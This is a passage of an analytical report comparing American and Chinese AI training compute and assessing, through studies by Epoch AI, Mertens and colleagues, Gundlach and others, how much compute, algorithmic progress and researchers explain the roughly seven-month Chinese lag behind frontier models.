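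Training compute figures for individual models are incomplete. Epoch AI's table of American and Chinese models, for example, has none for GPT-5.2. The best model also isn't always the one with the most training compute. Epoch AI thinks xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size, and suspects the same of ByteDance's Doubao Pro. The ratio of American to Chinese training compute can therefore differ depending on whether one compares each country's largest training run or its best model.

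Frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, close to the longer trend, which Epoch AI puts at 4.4-fold a year from 2010 to 2024. The current rate is harder to establish because developers disclose so little, but the growth of data centres gives some indication. A training run's compute is the number of chips multiplied by their speed, the fraction of that speed they achieve in practice, and the length of the run. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the record for compute at a single data centre has doubled every seven months, or about 3.3-fold a year. To sustain faster growth in their largest runs, labs would have to train for longer, use a greater share of each site, or spread a run over several sites. A reasonable estimate for now is three- to fivefold a year.

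A frontier training run needs only a small part of a country's chips. An H100 can perform about 10^15 16-bit operations a second, and a large run might achieve 40% of that. At this rate, about 21,000 H100s could do GPT-5's estimated 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP in three months. China's 2.8 million H100e could, on paper, do about 130 such runs at once. Whether a Chinese lab can train a model of that size therefore depends on how many suitable chips it can get in one place and how many it has left for everything else, rather than on China's total.

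### Pooling a smaller stock

A country with fewer chips could therefore match its rival's largest project if it concentrated them in one project. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China has 15% of the world's AI compute and puts two-thirds of it, or 10% of the world total, into one national project. American compute remains divided among companies, and the leading one has 15 to 20% of the world total. The US has five times as much compute as China, but its largest project has only 1.5 to 2 times as much as China's.

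More recent counts are less favourable to China. Epoch AI estimates that Google alone held about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world's total. With two-thirds of ChinaTalk's 2.8 million, the national project would have about 1.9 million, and Google would still have 2.7 times as much. The Chinese government would find it hard to requisition chips that companies rent in Malaysia or Norway. Without those chips, the project would have about 1.2 million H100e, and Google would have four times as much.

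However, Google rents some of its chips to other companies, including Anthropic, and uses others for its own services. If a fifth of its chips went to its main AI project, that project would have 1 million H100e, slightly less than the Chinese one. The Chinese project would also have nearly twice as much compute as xAI, which had roughly 660,000 H100e at the time.

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* says that China launched a national network in 2022 meant to pool computing power across the country, much as a grid shares electricity. Its target for 2025 was more than 300 exaflops (an exaflop is 10^18 operations a second). That equals roughly 150,000 to 300,000 H100s, depending on the precision of the arithmetic, or about 5 to 11% of ChinaTalk's estimate for China.

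Training is also harder on chips shared through a network than on chips in one place, because the chips have to combine their results after every batch, which is much easier when fast cables connect them. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100e, about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. In theory, the site could still complete a training run the size of GPT-5's in less than four weeks.

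Pooling chips on the scale of the AI Futures Project's scenario would leave Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent with less compute for their own customers and research. A single project might also try fewer different ideas than several competing labs. It would have to combine Nvidia and Huawei chips, which run on different software, or use only some of the chips it had collected.

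## Statistical studies of what compute explains

A count of chips doesn't show how much capability they produce. Researchers can study this by gathering data on many finished models and estimating how much of the difference in their scores is associated with differences in training compute. In the most detailed such study, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) conclude that compute is the main driver of progress at the frontier, but their data provide weaker evidence on whether it decides who reaches each capability level first.

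### A regression on 809 models

The study covers 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Most are open-weight models from a public leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. The study measures capability by scores, adjusted for guessing, on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from law to physics. It calculates training compute in the usual way, from the number of parameters and training tokens.

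Mertens and colleagues convert each score to log-odds, ln(score / (1 − score)), so that 50% becomes 0, 73% becomes 1 and 88% becomes 2. They then fit this equation:

log-odds = constant + 0.79 × log10(compute) + period + developer + remainder

The compute term adds 0.79 to the log-odds for each tenfold increase in training compute, enough to raise a score from 50% to 69%. The period term measures how much better later models do with the same compute, which the study treats as progress that all developers share. The developer term is a company's consistent advantage, the "secret sauce" of the title. The remainder is specific to each model.

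Each of these effects is equivalent to an amount of compute. The effect for the last period (July 2024 to March 2025) is 0.69, and 10^(0.69/0.79) is about 7.5. A model from the first period, which ended in September 2023, therefore needed about 7.5 times as much compute to get the same score. The midpoints of the two periods are about 19 months apart, which works out to a roughly 3.5-fold improvement a year. The effect for the middle period is 0.70, so the regression shows no improvement after it. That is hard to believe, and may reflect which models people uploaded more than the state of the art.

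Compute efficiency varies widely between developers. Microsoft's models are about 60 times as efficient as those of small developers, and DeepSeek's are 2.3 times as efficient. Efficiency also varies widely among models from the same company. Among the ten major developers, after adjusting for company and date, a model at the 90th percentile is 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th.

### A third of the variation, most of the frontier

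Compute accounts for 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models. Developers account for about 14% and shared progress for about 7%, which leaves 47% to individual models. The study also attributes 80 to 90% of the performance of frontier models to compute. This can be consistent with the 32% figure because it measures the level of performance at the frontier rather than the variation across all models.

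The 32% describes differences between models. Many of the entries are modified versions of the same base model, and Mertens and colleagues give every version the base model's token count, so compute can't explain why one version scores better than another.

The 80 to 90% figure is compute's share of the rise in a single model's score from a very low starting point. The published shares are consistent with a starting point of about 10^18 FLOP, presumably the smallest model in the data. The study assigns 4 × 10^27 FLOP to GPT-4.5, OpenAI's large model of February 2025, which is about nine and a half factors of ten higher. Compute therefore contributes about 7.5 log-odds. Shared progress adds 0.7, OpenAI's general efficiency adds 0.8, and GPT-4.5's own inefficiency subtracts 0.5, for a total of 8.5. Compute's share of that total is 88%.

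That share would hardly change for a follower. A model with a tenth of GPT-4.5's compute and the same other effects would get 6.7 of its 7.7 log-odds from compute, or 87%. So a high share shows that nobody builds a frontier model without a great deal of compute, but it barely distinguishes a leader from a lab with a tenth of its compute.

Mertens and colleagues also compare the best model in their first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best in their last, GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30% to 85%, a gain of 2.5 log-odds, while training compute grew about 5,000-fold. That growth alone would have added 2.9 log-odds, more than the actual gain.

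### From shares to order of arrival

The paper does not address who will lead, but it concludes that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without superior access to compute. Even if that is right, two labs that both have enormous amounts of compute could reach a given capability level in either order.

The variation between models gives a rough idea of how often the larger training run produces the better model. If the 41-fold spread follows a bell curve, its standard deviation is a factor of about 4.3 in efficiency. Suppose two equally good developers release models on the same day. The one that used twice the training compute would have the better model about 63% of the time, and one that used ten times as much would have it about 87% of the time. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, a doubling of compute equals about three months of growth, and the 41-fold spread equals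 about 18 months.

These odds probably understate how much compute helps a lab's best models. Some of the spread comes from specialised models and deliberately cheap ones, and some from errors in the compute figures. Still, a twofold advantage in compute looks too small to decide which lab reaches a capability level first.

The results for large models from major developers are more relevant to who reaches a capability level first. The sample has 61 of these models, all above the median for training compute. Among them, ten times the compute adds only 0.47 log-odds, enough to go from 50% to 61%. Compute, period and developer together explain 61% of the variation, and the remaining 39% is specific to individual models. Expressed as an equivalent increase in compute, shared progress is much larger than in the full sample, because its effect of 0.80 log-odds is now divided by 0.47. By the paper's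 conversion, it is equivalent to increasing compute about 50-fold over the whole span, or 11-fold a year.

Extra compute may improve scores less at large scale, but errors in the compute figures would produce the same pattern. If a model's recorded compute is partly noise, scores will correlate with it less strongly, the estimated slope will be too flat, and the regression will overstate the effect of better methods. Outsiders know least about the compute used for large proprietary models, so the 50-fold figure deserves little weight.

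### Guesses about compute

Mertens and colleagues rely on estimates for large proprietary models from LifeArchitect.ai, analyst Alan D. Thompson's website. He starts from an estimated parameter count and applies a typical ratio of tokens to parameters. The result for GPT-4.5 looks much too high. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 40% of the chips' peak speed, that would be 1.2 to 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP, or about one-thirtieth to one-seventh of the study's figure.

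With this correction, compute grew 150- to 700-fold between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, rather than 5,000-fold. Using the study's slope, this growth still accounts for 1.7 to 2.2 of the 2.5 log-odds gained. However, GPT-4 came out four months before Llama 2 70B and used about 25 times as much training compute, so Llama 2 70B was not the frontier model in 2023. From GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, compute grew perhaps 6- to 27-fold.

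The study also includes a check that leaves out Thompson's estimates, but this check overstates the training compute of the best remaining model, DeepSeek-V3. The study's figure of 10^25.8 FLOP matches a calculation that counts all 671 billion of the model's parameters, although it uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Counting only those gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, an eighteenth as much and in line with Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built on V3. With the lower figure, training compute grew only fourfold from Llama 2 70B to DeepSeek-V3. At the study's slope, this growth explains about a quarter of the improvement, whereas under the published figures compute explains most of it.

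The same mistake makes the study's ranking of OpenAI and DeepSeek very unreliable. The study overstates the compute, and so understates the efficiency, of important models on both sides. By the regression's estimate, OpenAI is about four times as efficient as DeepSeek among large models. If that were correct, the short Chinese lag would be even harder to explain.

Epoch AI had too little information about several proprietary models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, to estimate their training compute directly, so it inferred the compute from their benchmark scores. Using these estimates to test whether compute predicts benchmark scores is circular. They are accurate enough for many other purposes, since the method is off by a factor of 2.2 on average for models whose compute is known.

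A single exam is also a narrow measure of capability. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis with a set of hard mathematics problems, compute's share at the frontier was somewhat lower, at 73 to 75%, and shared progress was worth 11-fold rather than 7.5-fold. They excluded ten reasoning models because these models use much of their compute while answering. Including them lowers the estimated contribution of training compute to frontier progress, though compute remains the largest factor. The data end in March 2025, so they miss most of the reasoning models that have been at the frontier since.

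Better data would not remove every problem. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that labs decide how much compute to use after small experiments have shown them how good their methods are. If labs with better methods do bigger training runs, a regression attributes some of the benefit of the methods to compute. If they instead use less compute because they feel less need for it, the regression underestimates the effect of compute. The developer term in the Mertens study accounts for a company's constant advantage, but not for changes in its methods over time.

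Whitfill questions the common estimate that methods improve threefold a year, which comes from a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. Their data implied that models gain much less from extra training text than experiments with fixed methods had found (an exponent of 0.04 instead of 0.37). The estimated rate of progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, is inversely proportional to this exponent, so it could be nine times too high. Correcting for this would reduce threefold a year to about 13% a year. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the two exponents could differ for many other reasons.

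### How fast methods improve

In the paper that introduced the method behind the ECI, Ho and colleagues get around part of this problem by estimating the value of compute within families of models. Meta trained each generation of Llama in several sizes with the same methods and data, so differences within a generation should come from compute alone. Their equation is:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

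Here k is the increase in capability score for each unit increase in the natural log of compute, and b is the quality of the methods. Across the three Llama generations, k averages 0.168, on a scale where GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Ten times the compute therefore adds 0.39 to the score, a little over a third of the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. With k fixed at 0.168, b can be calculated for every model whose compute is known. Among frontier models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach a given score fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

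That estimate depends heavily on k, which comes from just 12 models. Llama 2 has a k of 0.20 and implies a fourfold yearly gain, while Llama 3.1 has a k of 0.12 and implies a 20-fold gain. The less compute is worth, the more of the observed progress must have come from methods. Ho and colleagues tried several other approaches, with these results:

| Approach | Yearly efficiency gain | Range |
|---|---|---|
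| k from Llama families, most capable models | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| k from Llama families, most efficient models | 9-fold | 3 to 40 |
| k from all models, most capable models | 2.7-fold | 1.1 to 6.5 |
| One regression on compute and release date | 20-fold | 7 to 40 |
| Direct comparison of models at the same level | 10-fold | 2 to 400 |

On the main estimate, methods added about 0.30 of the 0.55 points that the frontier gained each year, and compute added the rest. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a similar split for the length of the tasks that AI models can complete, with 46% of the growth coming from better algorithms and the rest from compute. In both splits, compute's contribution is far below 80 to 90%.

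Dates explain part of the difference. GPT-4.5 scores 0.49 above GPT-4 on Ho and colleagues' scale. If it used about 13 times the compute, the middle of the range above, then by their k, compute accounts for 0.43 of that gain, which is close to the share in the Mertens study. GPT-5 gained another 0.56 with a smaller final training run than GPT-4.5's, although Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) notes that OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 once experiments are included. Training compute may well explain most of the improvement in OpenAI's non-reasoning models up to early 2025, but it explains much less of the improvement after that.

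Other estimates of the yearly gain range widely, in part because they measure different things. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives two- to sixfold for training. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds about threefold, but for the cost of running a model rather than training it. Tadepalli pools one estimate for running models with three for training and gets about 2.5-fold, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds only about 1.6-fold when model size and the amount of data stay the same. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) argues that several estimates of three- or fourfold are about different quantities, so they should not be treated as confirming one another.

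Hardly any of these estimates fully count improvements in post-training, because labs publish little about how much compute it takes. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho guesses that the total improvement, including post-training, is about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. He suspects that much of it comes from better data, including text written by stronger models.

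### Matching a level that already exists

A higher estimate comes from Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Scher takes a score on the Artificial Analysis index and finds the first model to reach it, then each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before. The slope of a line fitted through these models shows how fast the compute needed for that score is falling.

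Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and did better on benchmarks with a tenth of the training compute. At that pace, the compute needed to reach a given score would fall about 40-fold a year. Across all the scores he considered, Scher found a weighted average of nearly 60-fold a year and a median of 16-fold.

The slopes for individual scores run from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. The highest begins with xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same score band with less than a tenth of the compute, by Epoch AI's estimates. The difference arose because xAI had used far more compute than that level required, not because training had become ten times as efficient in a week.

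Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, one of Ho's co-authors on the ECI paper, objected that the result depended mainly on Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, both widely seen as cases where a developer made up for inefficient methods with a lot of compute. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the weighted average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. Shah then withdrew the claim that the two models drove the result, though he thought the drop was large for removing what was really one influential model.

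Shah had other reasons to think the figure was too high. Developers tune newer models more heavily to benchmarks, and test questions leak into training data over time. Reasoning models also get some of their performance from compute used while answering, which a count of training compute leaves out. But he agreed that threefold was too low for this kind of progress. Their forecasts were similar. For the year to September 2026, Scher expected the compute needed for a score of 65 to fall 20-fold, and Shah expected about 13-fold.

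The median seems the better summary because one inefficient model can't change it much. A figure of roughly 10- to 20-fold a year also fits Ho and colleagues' direct comparison, which uses a different capability scale, although both analyses use Epoch AI's compute data.

### Which rate belongs in the lag formula

Catch-up efficiency is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. Frontier efficiency is how much improved methods help a developer reach a level that no model has reached. Catch-up efficiency can improve much faster. If the best model in the world took 10^25 FLOP, another developer might train a smaller model on its outputs and nearly match it with 10^24. As Epoch AI notes, this doesn't help a developer with 10^25 FLOP surpass the best model. Catching up is also easier because the follower knows the level is attainable, and because the first model to reach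 it may have used more compute than necessary.

The lag formula asks when a follower will reach a level the leader already has, so it needs the catching-up rate. The growth factor G is then the catching-up rate multiplied by the yearly growth of the follower's own training compute. The frontier rate doesn't appear in the formula at all, though it does affect how far the leader has moved on in the meantime, and so how many ECI points separate the two. With the follower's training compute growing fourfold a year, the lags in months are:

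| Yearly fall in compute needed to match a level | Lag at a ratio of 10 | Lag at a ratio of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 11.1 | 13.4 |
| 10-fold | 7.5 | 9.0 |
| 16-fold | 6.6 | 8.0 |
| 60-fold | 5.0 | 6.1 |

A seven-month lag implies that the compute needed to match a capability level, once someone has reached it, falls 13-fold a year if the compute ratio is 10 and 29-fold if it is 16. Scher and Shah consider both rates plausible. The short Chinese lag is about what one would expect at such rates, so it doesn't require Chinese labs to have better methods than American ones.

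This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the catching-up rate is itself based partly on Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek. The rate already includes whatever followers gain by copying methods or training on the leader's outputs, so applying a separate efficiency advantage (the E of the earlier formula) would count that gain twice. The rate also applies only while followers have a stronger model to match. A follower with a tenth of the leader's training compute would need methods more than ten times as efficient as the leader's to overtake it.

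## Training experiments and whether better methods can replace compute

Better methods and bigger training runs arrived together, so statistics on finished models are a poor guide to whether a follower could develop methods ten times as efficient as the leader's. Experiments can isolate a method's effect by training models that differ only in that method and comparing the compute each needs to reach the same result. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran such experiments on well-known changes to language models up to 2023 in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Most of the changes saved little compute, and the most valuable one saved more at larger scales.

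### Many small savings

They started with a very small Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, with 3.6 million parameters. They then swapped one component at a time for an alternative, usually an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss, which is its error in predicting the next token.

| Newer component | What it does | Compute saved |
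|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each layer instead of after | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range | 1.87-fold |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | Decides how far to shift each parameter | 1.67-fold |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding | Keeps track of word order | 1.44-fold |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU | Transforms signals within a layer | 1.17-fold |
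| Newer learning-rate schedules | Change the size of the steps during training | Under 1.05-fold |

These savings overlap. Separate tests of four changes suggested that undoing them all would raise the compute needed 3.55-fold, but undoing them together raised it only 1.33-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to measuring how much engines have improved by putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than a Model T did because its other parts don't suit the engine, so the test would exaggerate the improvement. The overlap may be smaller, since comparing individual training runs instead of fitted curves gives a combined saving of 2.7-fold.

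They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading design before 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward, while a Transformer can draw directly on every earlier token. At this small scale, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM. Adding published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens and one more architectural change brings the total reduction in compute to about 76-fold. The 2024 statistical study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated a 22,000-fold reduction for 2012 to 2023.

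### Savings that grow with compute

Most of the difference could come from methods that save more compute in larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers and LSTMs of many sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted this curve to each type:

loss = 1.9 + A × compute^(−α)

The 1.9 is loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α sets how fast the remaining loss falls as compute grows. It was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. A Transformer with the older components had an exponent of 0.089, so those components made little difference to scaling.

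A second change also mattered more at large scale. In 2020, OpenAI researchers advised labs to use most of any extra compute to make the model bigger. With ten times the compute, a lab would use about 5.4 times as many parameters and 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found it better to increase both about equally, or roughly 3.2-fold each, and trained a model called Chinchilla that way. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the compute saved by this change from published formulas instead of measuring it, and assumed labs had followed the earlier advice.

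To see what a difference in exponents means for competition, suppose that an old method has an exponent of 0.067 and a new one 0.093. Both have an excess loss of 1 at 10^22 FLOP. To match the new method at some larger amount of compute C, the old method would need (C / 10^22)^0.388 times as much, since 0.093 / 0.067 = 1.388. A small lab trains with 10^24 FLOP and a large one with 10^25:

| | Small lab | Large lab |
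|---|---|---|
| Excess loss with the old method | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Excess loss with the new method | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Compute saved by the new method | 6-fold | 15-fold |
| Compute saved by a method that works equally well at every scale | 2-fold | 2-fold |

If both labs adopt the new method, the gap between their losses widens by about a fifth. Reaching their new losses with the old method would take the large lab 24 times as much compute as the small lab, up from 10 times before. Some new methods therefore increase the lead of whoever has more compute, even when everyone can use them.

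The small lab isn't necessarily further behind in time. It still needs ten times its present compute to match the large lab's current model, or less if methods improve further. But scale-dependence suggests that methods improve more slowly than usually estimated. If labs train Transformers with more and more compute, the measured advantage of Transformers over LSTMs grows even if nobody invents anything new. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that one recent type of Transformer would appear to gain 63% a year in efficiency relative to LSTMs, but nothing relative to ordinary Transformers.

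Small experiments can also miss a method like this. At 10^21 FLOP, the new method in the example does only as well as the old one would with two-fifths of the compute. A lab that tested it only at that scale would probably drop it. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) adds that large experiments make good methods easier to spot. With today's compute, even a badly built Transformer would easily beat an LSTM, so discovering the Transformer would take less skill.

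### How far the small runs reach

Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight V100s, a chip from 2017. They extended the fitted curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, typical training compute for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, they estimate that replacing LSTMs with early Transformers reduces the compute needed 352-fold, rebalancing model size and data reduces it 3.7-fold, and everything else reduces it 2.6-fold. The combined reduction is about 3,360-fold, and the first two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

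The runs had used less than about 10^18 FLOP, so this extends the curves to at least 10,000 times as much compute. GPT-4 used about 1,600 times as much compute as the end point of the extended curves. Anson Ho of Epoch AI objects that the effect of scale might change with scale. OpenAI's 2020 advice was wrong partly because it was based on small models. The total is also very sensitive to the measured slopes. With the curves held in place at 10^16 FLOP, the total would be 485-fold if the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller, and 35,860-fold if the difference were 25% larger. Researchers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers and much less time on large LSTMs, so better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap.

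The evidence that Transformers save more compute at larger scales is fairly convincing, but the 3,360-fold total is only a rough guess. Every leading lab now uses Transformers, so the important question for today's competition is whether newer methods also save more compute at larger scales.

The benefit of some methods probably depends on scale. A mixture-of-experts model saves compute by using only a few parts of its network to process each token. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a twofold saving at every scale. Forethought cites one study that found a 7-fold saving at 10^22 FLOP and another that found a 20-fold saving at 10^20 FLOP, and in both the saving grew with compute. Forethought also considers it likely, but unproven, that reinforcement learning depends on scale, because a model has to succeed sometimes before training can reinforce its successes.

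Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, tested several methods in small models of two sizes. The methods they expected to work at any scale together reduced the compute needed by a factor of up to 3.5. Those they expected to need a lot of compute made the smaller models worse and matched the baseline only as model size increased.

Better data may not favour large labs in the same way. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined public training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years. At 10^19 FLOP, the newest data cut the compute needed 12-fold compared with the oldest, while the newest recipe cut it 3.7-fold. They suspect that careful filtering helps small models most, because large ones have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text too. But good data can be expensive, which again helps richer labs.

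With both kinds of improvement together, the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of only 1.57 a year. If that rate held for frontier models and training compute grew fourfold a year, a tenfold lead in compute would put a developer 15 months ahead, compared with 11 months if the compute needed fell threefold a year. Patel and Han left out reinforcement learning, text written by other models and any gains that appear only in larger runs, so 15 months is probably too long.

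### Out-inventing a richer lab

Labs with little compute have a strong reason to find methods that save it. Epoch AI notes that they may also take more risks, because a failed experiment wastes much more compute at a frontier lab whose training runs are many times larger. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests that researchers have developed methods that favour large training runs partly because labs kept expanding their runs. Researchers who expected to stay short of compute would look for methods that work well in small runs, as academics already do to some extent.

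DeepSeek is the usual example of better methods replacing compute. It trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a chip weakened to comply with American export rules. The company's *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) attributes this to designing the software and the model around the hardware. DeepSeek also invented a more compact way of storing what the model has read (multi-head latent attention) and a form of reinforcement learning that uses less compute (GRPO). Sanderson and colleagues compare V3's 2.8 million chip-hours with 30.8 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which did no better and was trained on faster chips. That makes V3 about 11 times as efficient as Llama, but the figure overstates V3's efficiency relative to the frontier because Llama 3.1 405B was notably inefficient.

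*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) offers broader evidence that inventing a method needn't take much compute. Barnett listed 36 methods used in pretraining Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used in the experiments in the papers that introduced them. The original Transformer paper used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. Researchers limited to eight H100s could have developed about half of the methods. Barnett concludes that export controls on chips are unlikely to slow the invention of new methods in rival countries.

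However, the compute needed for new methods is growing. Among methods that needed a significant amount, it rose about 2.5-fold a year. On that trend, the median new method would need 10^24 FLOP in 2028. That is a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate of DeepSeek-R1's training compute, so a leading Chinese lab could run one attempt, though not necessarily dozens at once.

Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and anything that closed labs kept secret. Testing whether a method works at frontier scale may take the most compute, even when coming up with it can take little. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, has described many methods that looked good in small runs and failed in large ones.

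In April 2026, Epoch AI argued that labs with less compute are unlikely to out-invent labs with more, which can run more experiments and hire more of the best people. OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers around $350,000 a year, about twice what DeepSeek pays even after adjusting for living costs. Compute-rich labs made most of the major discoveries, but this is weaker evidence that compute itself was necessary, since the Transformer needed only eight chips and Google could have attracted its inventors for other reasons.

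Inventions also spread in both directions between richer and smaller labs. When a smaller lab publishes a method or releases its model's parameters, richer labs can study them. Researchers move from OpenAI to smaller companies, and from universities and smaller companies to OpenAI. The AI Futures Project says that labs hire their competitors' researchers and question them about technical secrets. If a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute makes its training four times as efficient, the leader's advantage in effective compute falls from 10 times to 2.5 times, but it returns to 10 times once the leader copies the methods. If the methods work better at larger scale, the leader gains more from them than the inventor did.

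The smaller lab would have to use a more than tenfold improvement before the leader could copy it in order to overtake the leader. Epoch AI considers such improvements rare. Reasoning models may be an exception, with an early gain of roughly tenfold on some benchmarks, but OpenAI developed the first ones. Smaller labs can therefore probably narrow the gap with their own inventions, but they seem unlikely to close it for long that way.

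### Researchers in place of chips

A lab with less compute could also try to make up for it with more or better researchers. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. If it is well above 1, extra researchers can largely replace missing compute, but if it is near 0, they can't do much without more compute for experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Based on how much more compute per researcher the labs used as compute became cheaper relative to salaries, they estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which means that researchers can replace compute fairly easily. They then assumed that progress depends on how many experiments near frontier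 size a lab can run, and that each experiment takes more compute as frontier models grow. Under this assumption, the estimate was −0.10, or effectively zero.

The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every lab always used a third as much compute for research as for training. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs only 10%. They call the findings on substitution inconclusive.

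*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates that labs spend about two-thirds of their research budgets on compute and one-third on researchers. If labs spend this money efficiently, 1% more compute should raise research output by about 0.67%.

These estimates can be combined to work out how many researchers a lab would need if it had a tenth of the leader's research compute and wanted to match its output. With compute and researchers measured as multiples of the leader's, a standard formula is:

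output = (2/3 × compute^r + 1/3 × researchers^r)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/elasticity

When the elasticity is exactly 1, the formula becomes compute^(2/3) × researchers^(1/3).

| Elasticity of substitution | Researchers needed, as a multiple of the leader's |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 100 |
| 0.83 | No number is enough |
| 0 | No number is enough |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines the 0.83 value. It implies that an unlimited supply of brilliant researchers, working with today's compute, would improve methods only about 30 times as fast. In the table, even an unlimited number of researchers would give the smaller lab only about three-quarters of the leader's output.

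The AI Futures Project supposes, for the sake of argument, that China eventually has two to four times as much research talent as the United States. It says this would barely matter, because in its model even a thousandfold increase in talent speeds up progress only 25-fold. This seems to understate the value of more talent, since the first few extra researchers should help more than the last. With an elasticity of 1, four times as many researchers would produce about 1.6 times the output, but ten times the compute would produce 4.6 times as much, so the lab with more compute would still be well ahead.

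Better evidence would require experiments on the research process. Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning researchers different compute budgets and comparing how many useful methods they find. Until someone does this, it will remain very uncertain whether a lab can make up for having fewer chips by hiring more researchers. Only the most optimistic estimate gives a number of researchers that a lab could realistically hire.

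### Copying a method

Several labs copied OpenAI's reasoning models within months. DeepSeek, for example, released R1 about four months after o1. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of o1's announcement, though that would have been a working version inside the lab, not a finished product.

A better-documented case is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Seven months after DeepMind unveiled it, a small academic team published a similar program called RoseTTAFold. The team knew the rough design of AlphaFold 2 but not the exact architecture or training methods, which DeepMind published only on the day RoseTTAFold came out. This general description was enough for the team to get close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy, but not to match it. On one measure, RoseTTAFold scored about 80% and AlphaFold 2 about 90%. Epoch AI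 estimates that RoseTTAFold used roughly half as much training compute as AlphaFold 2.

A lab that knows every detail of a method still has to train a model with it. If the method changes the network's architecture, the old parameters usually won't fit, so the lab has to pretrain a new model. DeepSeek-V3's training would have taken about 57 days if all 2,048 chips had run continuously.

A new reinforcement learning method can be quicker to copy than a new pretraining method because a lab can apply it to a model it has already pretrained. DeepSeek did this when it built R1 on V3, which helps explain how it followed OpenAI so quickly.

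The follower also has to work out details that the leader didn't publish and adapt the method to its own data and chips. That takes experiments, and each failed one adds to the delay. The leader has usually finished its model some time before announcing it, and it keeps improving its next one while the follower trains. A follower that only copied methods after their release would therefore stay some months behind, even with as much compute as the leader.

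## Measured delays between American and Chinese models

Chinese models have trailed American ones for as long as anyone has scored both on the same scale. Since 2023, every model that set a new record on the ECI has come from an American developer. Over that time, the Chinese lag has averaged seven months, according to Epoch AI, and ranged from 4 to 14 months. The longest lag was the first, when no Chinese model matched GPT-4, released in March 2023, until May 2024.

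### How long each level took

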